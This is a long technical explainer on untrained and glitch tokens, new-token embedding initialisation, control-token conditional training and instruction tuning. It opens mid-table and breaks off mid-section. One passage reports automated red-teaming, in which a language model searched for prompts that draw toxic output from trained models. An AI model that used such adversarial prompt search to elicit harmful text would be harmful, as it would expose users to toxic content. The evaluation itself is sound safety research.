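| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |

The embedding of an untrained token in Qwen3.8-27B has about a quarter of the usual length, so rescaling could restore most of its magnitude. The embedding of a reserved token in MiniCPM5-2B is exactly zero. A developer who put one of these unused tokens into a prompt would be adding an arbitrary vector in Qwen3.8-27B and a zero vector in MiniCPM5-2B.

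Zhang and colleagues also checked the use of row lengths with byte tokens. All four vocabularies include a token for each of the 256 bytes, but 13 bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Among the 128 high-valued bytes, which encode non-English characters and symbols, only those 13 had unusually short rows, and they did in every model. The rest looked well trained, even a few that never appeared in the study's 540-megabyte text sample. Row length therefore separates tokens that never occurred from tokens that did, but it is much less useful for ranking common tokens, because in three of the four models the most frequent tokens had shorter rows than moderately frequent ones.

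Developers can find tokens that a model would never see by counting how often each token occurs in the corpus before training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a model with 120 billion parameters, describes such an audit of a 131,072-token vocabulary. A large group of tokens never occurred. They included native numerals, as well as tab indentations and Windows line endings, which an earlier cleaning step had removed from the code. The report recommends changing the corpus so that it contains such tokens.

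Tokenizer design also matters. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers for Indian languages that shared the first 90% of their vocabularies. One filled the remaining 10% with multi-word entries and the other with more word pieces. Models trained with the multi-word tokenizer had far fewer tokens whose rows resembled those of deliberately unused dummy tokens.

A finished model's weights alone can be enough to detect a glitch token. Miyashita also detected a Chinese one in GPT-OSS-120B's output matrix. Users had already reported that token, so the result shows that the method can find a known case, but not how many it misses.

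### Reserved tokens and faults in fine-tuning

Some base models are released with untrained tokens that users will need when they fine-tune the model into an assistant. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Linear-48B-Base, for example, has special tokens for the start of a user's turn and the end of a message. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that both have near-zero input rows. Anyone who fine-tunes it into an assistant using the model's own chat format will put these tokens into every conversation.

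A near-zero embedding for an unseen token is usually harmless in a standard transformer, because attention adds information from other tokens at that position. It can cause serious trouble in gated models, which replace some or all attention layers with a running summary of the text so far. In many of these layers, the current token's vector controls how much of the summary gets through. A near-zero vector lets almost nothing through, so the position stays near zero for several layers. At each of these layers, RMSNorm divides by a tiny number, which can multiply the gradient by up to 1,000 during backpropagation. These increases compound across layers, so the gradient of the token's embedding can grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

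Training programs normally limit large gradients by clipping, which shrinks all gradients together if their combined size exceeds a limit. The program calculates that size by squaring the gradients and adding the squares. If a gradient is above about 1.84 × 10^19, its square is too large for the usual 32-bit number format and becomes infinity. The program then divides by infinity, which turns every gradient in the batch into zero, and reports no error.

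Liu, Sun and colleagues reproduced this while training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an Nvidia hybrid model, on Telugu text. 62 near-zero rows caused the program to discard the gradients on 19.8% of steps. Clipping the input embeddings separately fixed the problem and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 13.44 to 13.04.

LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, avoids the fault because it normally computes no gradient for the embedding matrix. But the chat tokens' rows then stay near zero, so the tuned model would have little besides position and surrounding text to distinguish a user marker from an end marker.

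Weight decay can also damage rows that a developer wants to leave unchanged. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a run that was supposed to train only newly added rows. The team set the gradients of all the old rows to zero, but AdamW's weight decay kept shrinking them. The training loss looked normal while scores on English tests fell to nearly random. The team fixed this by saving the old rows before each step and restoring them afterwards.

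### New IDs, new strings and new definitions

An untrained token differs from an unfamiliar word, which is usually made of tokens the model saw in training. The tokenizer splits an invented word such as "unbananaed" into familiar pieces, and the model's layers can often combine them into a reasonable guess at the meaning.

Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, gives the example of GPT-2, which splits "Frodo" into "F", "ro" and "do", none of which refers to a hobbit. Given a sentence about Aragorn, Frodo and Lothlorien, the model's continuation still mentioned the Ring.

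A model can respond differently to the same letters depending on how the tokenizer splits them. Li and colleagues asked a GPT-3 model about the game studio Nitrome. When the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", the model answered properly. Removing a space made "TheNitrome" a single token, and the model discussed curry instead. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting glitch tokens by retokenizing them locally, without changing the model's weights.

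A prompt can define a new word. Suppose it begins, "In this conversation, 'dax' means to answer in two sentences." When "dax" appears later, attention can bring in information from the definition. This changes no weights, so the word loses its new meaning once the definition leaves the context. The effect also depends on the model having learned the ordinary words in the definition during training.

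Defining an untrained token this way is harder because the model has to recognise the token when it comes up again, which is difficult if its input row is near zero or almost identical to many others. If the model also has to write the token, the token's output row makes it less likely to do so. In Land and Bartolo's repetition prompt, 19 consecutive examples were not enough to make a model produce an under-trained token.

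*To See the Unseen* offers further evidence from logic problems, where the problem alone defines each symbol's role. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was fine-tuned on problems with 80 symbols. Accuracy reached 90% after about 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, and after about 5,000 when they were unused tokens. The paper suggests that the unused tokens' similar rows may have slowed learning, but the model had also been trained on the letters and words before.

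### The starting value of a new row

A developer who adds a token to a trained model has to choose initial values for its embedding row. Hewitt showed that the common default, small random values, can ruin the model's output before any fine-tuning. He added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2 as single tokens and prompted it with "Dogs are great because they are". The model continued with "Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Frodo Aragorn".

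The softmax formula explains why. A row of zeros has a score of 0 in every context, and exp(0) = 1. If Z is the sum of exp(score) over the old vocabulary, the new token's probability is

p(new) = 1 / (Z + 1)

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a softmax, so pretraining can leave all the old scores very negative without harm. Suppose each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens had a score of −20. Then Z, the sum of their exponentials, would be about 0.0001, and a new token with a score of 0 would get a probability of 99.99%. Starting the new token's vector at small random values has a similar effect because its score is then close to 0.

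Hewitt recommends initially setting the new token's row to the average of all existing rows. The new token's score is then the average of the old scores. Because the exponential function is convex, exp(average score) can't exceed the average of the old scores' exponentials, Z/n, where n is the size of the old vocabulary. The new token's probability is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), or about 0.002% for GPT-2. In Hewitt's tests with 100 added words, this starting point sped up fine-tuning in three of four models. It made no difference in the fourth, GPT-2 Large, whose scores did not have the problem.

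This guarantee applies only until the new token appears in the text. As an input, an average row blends the whole vocabulary and has no particular word's meaning. A developer can give a token a more specific start by using the rows of related tokens. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion* split each new token into its old pieces and averaged their rows, separately for the input and output matrices. The average doesn't record the order of the pieces, but it puts the new row near vectors that the layers can use.

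If the word is already a single token, the developer can copy its row. The copy has the same effect in a prompt as the original word, because the layers receive the same vector. Experiments that try to confine an unwanted behaviour to a label have used both copied and random rows, and a later section covers them.

The token named "aligned" would work the same way. Its name is a label for humans, and the model receives only the vector. If the developer copies the row for the English word " aligned", the token starts with everything the model learned from that word, including its uses for wheels and planets. Putting the token at the start of a prompt would then do no more than typing the word there. For the token to mean good behaviour specifically, the developer has to train the model on text that shows the connection, or at least train the token's vector.

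## Labelling pretraining text with control tokens

A developer can build that connection into pretraining by putting the token in front of every piece of text that has the desired property. This method is called conditional training. The loss is the same as in ordinary pretraining, except that the control token c is now part of the context:

loss = −log p(actual next token | c, all the tokens before it)

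The model therefore learns p(text | c), the distribution of text that followed the control token c, as well as p(text) for the whole corpus.

Suppose the words "You are a" occur 1,000 times in a corpus. A labeller has put the token "good" before 700 of these sentences and "bad" before the other 300. The next word is "genius" in 140 of the good sentences and 15 of the bad ones, and "liar" in 7 of the good sentences and 90 of the bad ones. With enough training, the model's probabilities approach these frequencies:

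| Label before the sentence | p("genius") | p("liar") |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 20% | 1% |
| "bad" | 5% | 30% |
| none, in a model trained without labels | 15.5% | 9.7% |

The last row is a weighted average of the other two. For "liar", the probability is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% = 9.7%. A user who wants polite text puts "good" at the start of the prompt to get the probabilities in the first row.

The control tokens' names don't affect what the model learns. If the developer swapped the names "good" and "bad" before training, the result would be the same model with the names reversed.

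### Labels taken from a text's source

Researchers had already conditioned smaller models on style labels. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a model with 1.63 billion parameters. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text, cut into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, and began each sequence with a code for its source. The roughly 50 codes covered sources such as Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books, Amazon reviews and some forty Reddit forums. The team already knew where the text came from, so nobody had to judge it to assign the codes.

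The codes changed how the model continued the same prompt. Given "A knife" after the code "Horror", it wrote a scene with a scream and a spider's burning tears. After "Reviews", it called the knife a good tool and gave it 4 out of 5. A user could narrow the "Reviews" code by adding a rating, and a rating of 1.0 produced complaints about a flimsy phone case.

For ordinary web pages, the label was the page's address. Keskar and colleagues made up addresses for CNN articles about a US president meeting a British prime minister, changing only the year. The model wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. The address made these names likely, but the articles could still be wrong. In the 2007 article, Bush meets Tony Blair in September, although Blair had left office in June.

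A code's effect depends on the text it labelled in training, even when its name suggests something else. The code "Alone" marked posts from a forum for people who choose not to have children, and "Diet" marked posts from a forum specifically about the keto diet. A user who typed "Alone" to get an essay on solitude would be judging the code by its name instead of its training text.

The same model can also work backwards from a text to the code that makes it most likely. By Bayes' rule,

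p(c | text) ∝ p(text | c) · p(c)

Keskar and colleagues gave all codes the same prior probability p(c) and ranked the sources for short statements. The top source for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but removing the full stop changed it to a forum for simple explanations. They warn that the ranking measures how strongly a code is associated with a text, not whether the text is true.

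*CTRL* presents samples as evidence of control but does not report how often a code failed. A code that names a text's source sets many properties at once. "Wikipedia" brings a neutral tone, but also an encyclopedia's subjects and layout. To control one property separately, a developer needs a label for it.

### Labels for good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues used such labels in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) for three separate goals: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. They trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic labeller scored each sentence or line of code, and the team put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it according to the score. They left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved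 the models' general ability.

They compared standard training with five objectives that use the scores:

- **Conditional training** adds the two tokens.
- **Filtering** drops documents with poor average scores and repeats the remaining ones to reach the same number of training tokens.
- **Unlikelihood training** lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences.
- **Reward-weighted regression** gives better-scoring sentences more weight in the loss.
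- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same after subtracting a prediction of the score.

To measure toxicity, the team generated 4,096 samples from each model and averaged the toxicity probabilities given by Detoxify, a classifier. The average was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training with a "good" token at the start of each sample, about a 13-fold reduction. The average for conditional training was still falling when training ended.

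The model had also learned to write the labels, since they were part of its training text, so it could have labelled its own next sentence "bad". For toxicity and personal information, Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of both label tokens to zero during generation. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the control token and this restriction.

Conditional training did little harm to these small models' general ability. The conditionally trained models were slightly more accurate than the standard ones on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the conditionally trained models averaged 71.4 in the toxicity experiment and 72.5 in the personal-information experiment, compared with 72.1 for standard training in both. These differences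 are about the size of the variation between runs. Reward-weighted regression averaged only 58.2 in the toxicity experiment.

Conditional training did less well on code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, standard training beat it, and filtering and both regression methods matched or beat it. Filtering also reduced style violations the most. However, conditional training was the only method that, across all three goals, no other method beat on both reducing the unwanted property and staying close to GPT-3's output, the paper's measure of general ability.

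Korbak and colleagues then had another language model search for prompts that would draw out the unwanted behaviour. After ten rounds, the worst prompt found for the standard model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. The scores were still rising in the last round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have pushed them higher. The team also tried adding the tokens only during fine-tuning, which the next section covers.

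Labelling bad text keeps it in the training data, so the model can learn facts and grammar from a rude sentence while associating the rudeness with the label "bad". Korbak and colleagues argue that filtering out all undesirable text severely reduces a model's capabilities, and that less varied data can make it less robust. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues used both methods, combining harmfulness tags with filtering, rephrased text and examples of refusals.

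### What the labeller measured

A classifier makes mistakes, and the model learns from the labels it actually gets. Suppose 10% of the text in a corpus is toxic. The classifier misses 20% of the toxic text and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 sentences:

| | Marked "good" | Marked "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

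Of the 875 sentences marked "good", 20 are toxic, or about 2.3%. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would write toxic sentences about 2.3% of the time after "good". That is much lower than 10%, but more training on the same labels would not reduce it further.

A stricter threshold shifts errors from the "good" token to the "bad" one. If the classifier missed only 5% of toxic text but wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, about 0.8% of "good" text would be toxic. About 74% of "bad" text would be harmless, so the "bad" token would mostly stand for ordinary writing. Korbak and colleagues list a very strict toxicity threshold of 0.00056, which means a sentence was labelled "good" only if Detoxify gave it at most about a 0.06% chance of being toxic.

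These errors also affect the measurement. In the example, the classifier passed every sentence marked "good", including the 20 toxic ones. If the same classifier scored the output of a model that reproduced the "good" text perfectly, it would detect no toxicity, although the true rate would be 2.3%. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to label the training text and to score the samples. The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 is therefore strong evidence that the model learned Detoxify's standard, but weaker evidence about what human readers would find toxic.

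The labels for the other two goals matched those goals less closely. The tool for personal information looked for email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns, and for any name of a person, place or organisation. A sentence about Napoleon in Paris would therefore count as "bad", while one revealing the illness of "the woman next door" would count as "good". For code, the labeller checked only the formatting, so "good" code could still give wrong answers.

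Labelling text "aligned" is a harder version of this problem. The labeller must turn a broad idea of good conduct into a test it can apply to billions of sentences, most of which aren't about conduct. The token will then stand for whatever passes that test.

### When a label is worth using

A model learns to use a label only if doing so lowers its loss. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this condition with information theory. Let C be the text so far, Y the text that comes next, and F the label for Y. The lowest average loss that any model could reach on Y is the entropy H(Y | C) if it has no label, and H(Y | C, F) if it has one. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

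I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

This has to be greater than zero. It is zero if the labels are random or if the earlier text already reveals the label. In both cases, the model can predict the text just as well without the label.

For a label that a classifier computes from the next sentence, we can find the size of the difference. Mutual information is symmetric, so

I(Y; F | C) = H(F | C) − H(F | C, Y)

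The last term is zero because running the classifier on the sentence gives the label. That leaves H(F | C), the uncertainty about the label before the sentence begins.

In the example, 12.5% of sentences have the label "bad". If the earlier text gives no hint of the label, the uncertainty is

−0.125 · log 0.125 − 0.875 · log 0.875 ≈ 0.38

For a sentence of 25 tokens, the label can therefore lower the loss by about 0.015 per token on average. The model can learn most from the label when the context leaves its value uncertain. If the earlier text is a string of insults that makes "bad" 99% certain, the uncertainty is only 0.056, or about 0.002 per token.

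This may explain why Korbak and colleagues got substantially better results by labelling sentences than by labelling whole documents, the method used in earlier work. After a few paragraphs, a document's text is usually enough to predict its label, so the label adds almost no information. A new label before each sentence continues to add information, especially where the text changes from polite to rude or the reverse. Castillo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the training text itself, splicing segments together so that earlier text predicts less of what follows.

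The condition concerns the average over the training data. A label can meet it and still have little influence on a prompt that strongly suggests the opposite of the label, because the model has rarely seen the two together.

### Web addresses as labels in larger models

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) brought back source labels for a different purpose, to make pretraining more efficient. They put the domain name of each document's website in front of the document. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model learned to use the labels as context but not to generate them. They removed the labels for the last 10% of training. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

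A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for standard training on the same amount of data. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data. MeCo also helped at the other sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with two other corpora. Each result comes from a single training run, although the team argues that variation between runs should be small.

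The last 10% matters because users often give a model text without a label, and a model trained only on labelled text does badly on it. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average fell to 50.3, well below standard training. Mixing in 10% unlabelled text from the start also solved the problem, with an average of 56.4.

This gain did not depend on the websites' names. Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, and the average was again 56.7. The labels only needed to show which documents came from the same site. This is clear evidence, at a realistic scale, that a label gets its effect from the text it accompanies.

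Another advantage of readable addresses is that even invented ones can work, because their pieces also occur in other addresses and in ordinary text. Gao and colleagues invented a website for each benchmark, such as a fact-quiz site for science questions. Adding these addresses to the prompts raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but barely changed the standard model's. A random string for an invented site could not work in this way, since nothing in training would connect it to quizzes. In a test of everyday reasoning without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the real address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

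The team also generated text after the address of English Wikipedia and scored it with Detoxify, following Korbak and colleagues' set-up. Its toxicity was several times lower than that of text generated without an address. The team didn't use Detoxify to label the training text here, so this result avoids the circularity described earlier. But the address is a crude tool for safety, because it presumably also makes the model write more like an encyclopedia.

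### When labels harm a model

A label can stop a model from learning to work out the same information from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial languages. Each sentence came from one of 32 (2^5) possible grammars, made by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. Half of the training sentences began with labels showing which rules applied at some or all of the levels, and the other half began with blank tokens instead.

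The team then gave the models the beginning of a sentence without labels and counted how often they completed it grammatically:

| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained on three or five labelled levels almost always failed with short prompts. They recovered with longer prompts, and some did better than the model trained without labels.

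Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the task in two. To continue an unlabelled text x with y, a model has to infer the label j and then write text that fits it:

p(y | x) = Σ_j p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

Labels make the second step, p(y | x, j), easier to learn. But the model gets less practice at the first step, p(j | x), because half of the training sentences include the answer. Only a long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this. The team tested this by training simple classifiers to predict the grammar from the models' hidden states. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labelled levels.

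One result doesn't fit this explanation well. If these models were so much worse at inferring the grammar from short prompts, they should also have been worse at predicting tokens early in a sentence. Yet without labels, their next-token loss was within 0.0005 of the other models' at every reported position. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that gains in one step offset losses in the other, but the two would have to cancel almost exactly each time.

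The grammar study is compatible with the MeCo results, because Gao and colleagues' main benchmarks gave the model five worked examples before each question, which made the prompts long enough to show the topic and format clearly. A chatbot that often gets one-line questions is closer to the short-prompt case, though a real language gives more clues in five tokens than an artificial one with 32 similar grammars.

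### Which labels speed up training

The type of label matters too. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with various labels before each document. They left out the label 10% of the time and tested the models without any label content. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks.

| Label before each document | Possible values | Average |
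|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score to one decimal place | 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from fixed lists | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | unlimited | 47.3 |
| Full web address | unlimited | 47.7 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 1 | 47.1 |

The model needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion when its training text was labelled with either full addresses or the finer quality score. Using both labels together brought no further gain. Fan and colleagues conclude that only fine-grained labels speed up training.

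This holds when we compare the two quality scores, or the two kinds of topic label. But a score with 26 possible values helped and a topic label with 576 did not, so the amount of information in a label can't be the whole explanation. The differences are also small, at most one point, although the team averaged three runs for the labels that beat standard training.

The five identical tokens sped up training even though they are the same for every document and so carry no information about it, which makes I(Y; F | C) zero. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, and suggest that the model had learned to use them to keep track of quality. But a token that precedes every document can't select one kind of text over another, so a gain in training speed is not evidence that a label can control the output.

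Korbak and colleagues' two control tokens greatly reduced toxicity but improved general ability only a little. A developer who wants to control a model's behaviour needs a label that separates wanted from unwanted text, and two values can be enough.

Fan and colleagues also placed labels after documents instead of before them, so the model had to predict the label from the text. Some labels improved its benchmark scores in this position too. But a label placed after a document can't directly control it, because the model generates the text first.

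### Choosing labels before training

Conditional training requires developers to choose the labels in advance, which Castillo and colleagues call the problem of pre-committing. If developers later want to control something they didn't label, they have to repeat the whole of pretraining, which would be very expensive for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

Labelling can take little compute or a lot. Korbak and colleagues argue that a labeller can be much smaller than the model in training, so scoring the corpus adds little to the total compute. Using web addresses as labels takes no extra compute. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a short topic for each document. This took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model, and the topics worked no better than web addresses.

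Developers can reduce the problem by using labels that leave more choices open. Castillo and colleagues replace "good" and "bad" with 844 labels for features of the text, which they derive automatically from another model's internal activity. Users can combine these labels to describe something nobody planned for. Web addresses are similarly flexible, as the invented quiz site showed. Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a diet forum with the format of a translation task, and the model wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing weight, although its training data never paired that code with that format.

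Graded labels, such as scores from 0 to 9, also let the user choose after training how high to aim, as with the star ratings in *CTRL*. If the only labels are "good" and "bad", the threshold between them is fixed once training starts.

Control tokens cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the pretraining labels. Labels based on website addresses can separate Wikipedia from 4chan, but not honest posts from dishonest ones on the same forum. If a developer decides after pretraining that honesty matters, they need new labelled examples, and fine-tuning the finished model on them is cheaper than repeating pretraining.

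## What instruction tuning and fine-tuning change

Instruction tuning, the best-known form of fine-tuning, turns a base model into one that answers by default. Fine-tuning normally updates weights that the model uses for every prompt, so it can change responses to prompts unlike any in the new data. A control token affects only responses to prompts that contain it.

### Instruction tuning step by step

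The developer starts with instructions paired with good responses. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", with a response that begins "Tiramisu is made by". A program joins each pair into one sequence, with a tag before the instruction, another before the response, and an end token after it. The model predicts every next token as in pretraining, but only the response tokens count towards the loss:

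loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the instruction with its tags, and y_t is the t-th token of the response. The loss leaves out the instruction's tokens, which developers call masking the instruction, so the model gets no direct training in writing users' requests. The instruction is still part of the context, so backpropagation reaches the input rows of its tokens and the layers that process them.

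Suppose the base model gives "Tiramisu" a probability of 0.01 as the first token of the response. Training adjusts weights throughout the network to raise that probability. The model uses the same weights for questions about taxes and train times, so its responses to those shift slightly too. Over many varied examples, adjustments that make answering more likely in general add up, while those that help with only one recipe tend to stay small.

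Masking the instruction during training is common but not necessary. Hewitt and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2024), who got better results by training on both the instruction and the response.

The names of the tags hardly matter. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments with tags named "A" and "B" instead of "user" and "assistant", and reached the same conclusions.

### Training on preferences and rewards

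Instruction tuning shows the model only good responses. In a later reinforcement stage, the model writes its own responses to a prompt x, and each response y receives a score r(x, y). The score may come from a separate reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, or from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

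where π is the model in training and π_start is a frozen copy from the start of the stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) over the responses that π writes, so it grows as the model moves away from the copy. This penalty discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, and β sets its strength.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

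π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model answers a request 10% of the time and otherwise continues with more requests. Answers score 1 and everything else scores 0. With β = 1, the share of answers rises to 23%. With β = 0.25, exp(r/β) is about 55 for an answer, and the share rises to 86%.

This ideal solution only changes the probabilities of text the starting model could already write. In practice, training only approximates it, and some developers weaken or drop the penalty. Direct preference optimization is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model.

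### One prompt in three models

A base model prompted with "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", because some of its training text is lists of requests. Suppose 10% of lines like this came from pages where an answer followed, and 90% came from lists. The model would then answer about 10% of the time.

The user could instead put two other requests first, each with a full answer. If an answered request is 20 times as likely on a page of answers as in a list, two of them raise the odds of an answer from 1:9 to 400:9, or about 98%. The model's weights don't change. The examples are evidence about what kind of text this is, and without them the probability returns to 10%.

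An instruction-tuned model answers without examples because training has changed its default. We can describe all three cases with the formula used earlier for unlabelled text, where k is a kind of text, such as a list of requests or a page of answers:

p(y | x) = Σ_k p(k | x) · p(y | k, x)

Examples in the prompt change x, which changes the probability of each kind of text k. A control token from conditional training is also part of x, but it specifies k almost directly. Fine-tuning changes the function p(k | x), so the same prompt leads to a different mixture of kinds. It can also change p(y | k, x), the way the model writes each kind of text. The formula shows which part of the calculation each method changes, though a real model need not contain a list of separate kinds.

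A model trained with control tokens produces its usual mixture of good and bad text if the user leaves out the token "good". An instruction-tuned model doesn't depend on such a token, but a developer who wants its old behaviour back needs the old weights or more training. A model trained with both "good" and "bad" labels can produce either kind of text on request.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on labelled examples so that the new behaviour depends on a token. Role markers, which separate the user's text from the assistant's, get their function this way.

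### Does tuning only select abilities?

If tuning mostly changes which kind of text a model writes, a small dataset might be enough. Zhou and colleagues argued this in *LIMA* (2023), where they fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples and it became good at following instructions. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment training then teaches it which format to use with users.

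Lin and colleagues went further with URIAL (2023), which involves no training and instead puts an explanation and a few example answers into a base model's prompt. They also found that tuning changed a model's next token in relatively few cases.

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of instruction tuning they could remove. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on the responses from the LIMA dataset and left every instruction blank. The training data therefore contained examples of good responses but no information about which instruction each one answered. They then used a language model to compare the tuned models' responses with those of a model with ordinary instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

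| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2 | Win rate, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained without instructions came close to the normally tuned ones. Some responses reveal their instruction by restating it, but removing the restatements barely changed OLMo's result. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment that left out the user's tag as well as the instruction during training. The models could still process instructions placed after that tag at test time.

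Hewitt and colleagues used a ranking test to check whether a model gives an instruction's real response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. The Llama-2 base model did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. The base model could already match responses to instructions, but it gave responses to instructions in general too little probability to write them.

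Narrow training also had broad effects. The model trained on poems wrote in verse when the request resembled its training data, but it could still answer other requests with ordinary recipes or biographies. This helps a developer who wants a general habit from a small dataset, but is less helpful to one who wants a narrow change, because changes to shared weights can spread well beyond the examples. Not every dataset has this effect, as the chess games show.

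Hewitt and colleagues even got instruction following without training the base model. They combined its probabilities with three handwritten rules that gradually made ending the response more likely, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons. OLMo gave similar results, although its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on such data, though stray examples on the web are hard to rule out.

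These experiments measure whether a response is roughly what the user asked for. They don't show that tuning can never add an ability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make the claim precise. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

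The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of small weight changes. If a very short program reaches high performance, most of the necessary information must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

The limits were often tiny. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' best score with the 7-billion-parameter version was 67.6% after pretraining and 1.1% before it, when the weights were random.

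Post-training made this performance much easier to reach. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. Part of the improvement may come from practice on the test format, since the post-training data included GSM8K's training examples.

Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues, had pointed out that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this and account for it in their definition, under which a task can be simple at one level of performance and complex at a higher one. Their results are also consistent with post-training adding something to the model. The best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 58.4% before post-training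 to 82.8% after it. A better search might have got a higher score from the pretrained model, but the experiment doesn't show that this is possible.

Post-training can improve or worsen how well a model's answers use the information in its hidden states. In *Represented but misread*, simple classifiers trained on hidden states could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI. The models could not do so in their answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average. However, post-training improved answers about whether negated statements were true. Classifiers had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on this task in every model, but several base models failed to use that information in their answers until they were post-trained.

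Fine-tuning therefore changed how the models used information they already had. Adding only 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers about newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed them for chat messages. So even if tuning only selects among existing abilities, it can select the wrong one for text unlike its examples.

### What reinforcement learning adds

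Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it greatly improves scores on maths and programming. To test whether these gains reflect new abilities, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes an efficiency improvement, where the trained model solves a problem more reliably, from a capability expansion, where it solves a problem the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts.

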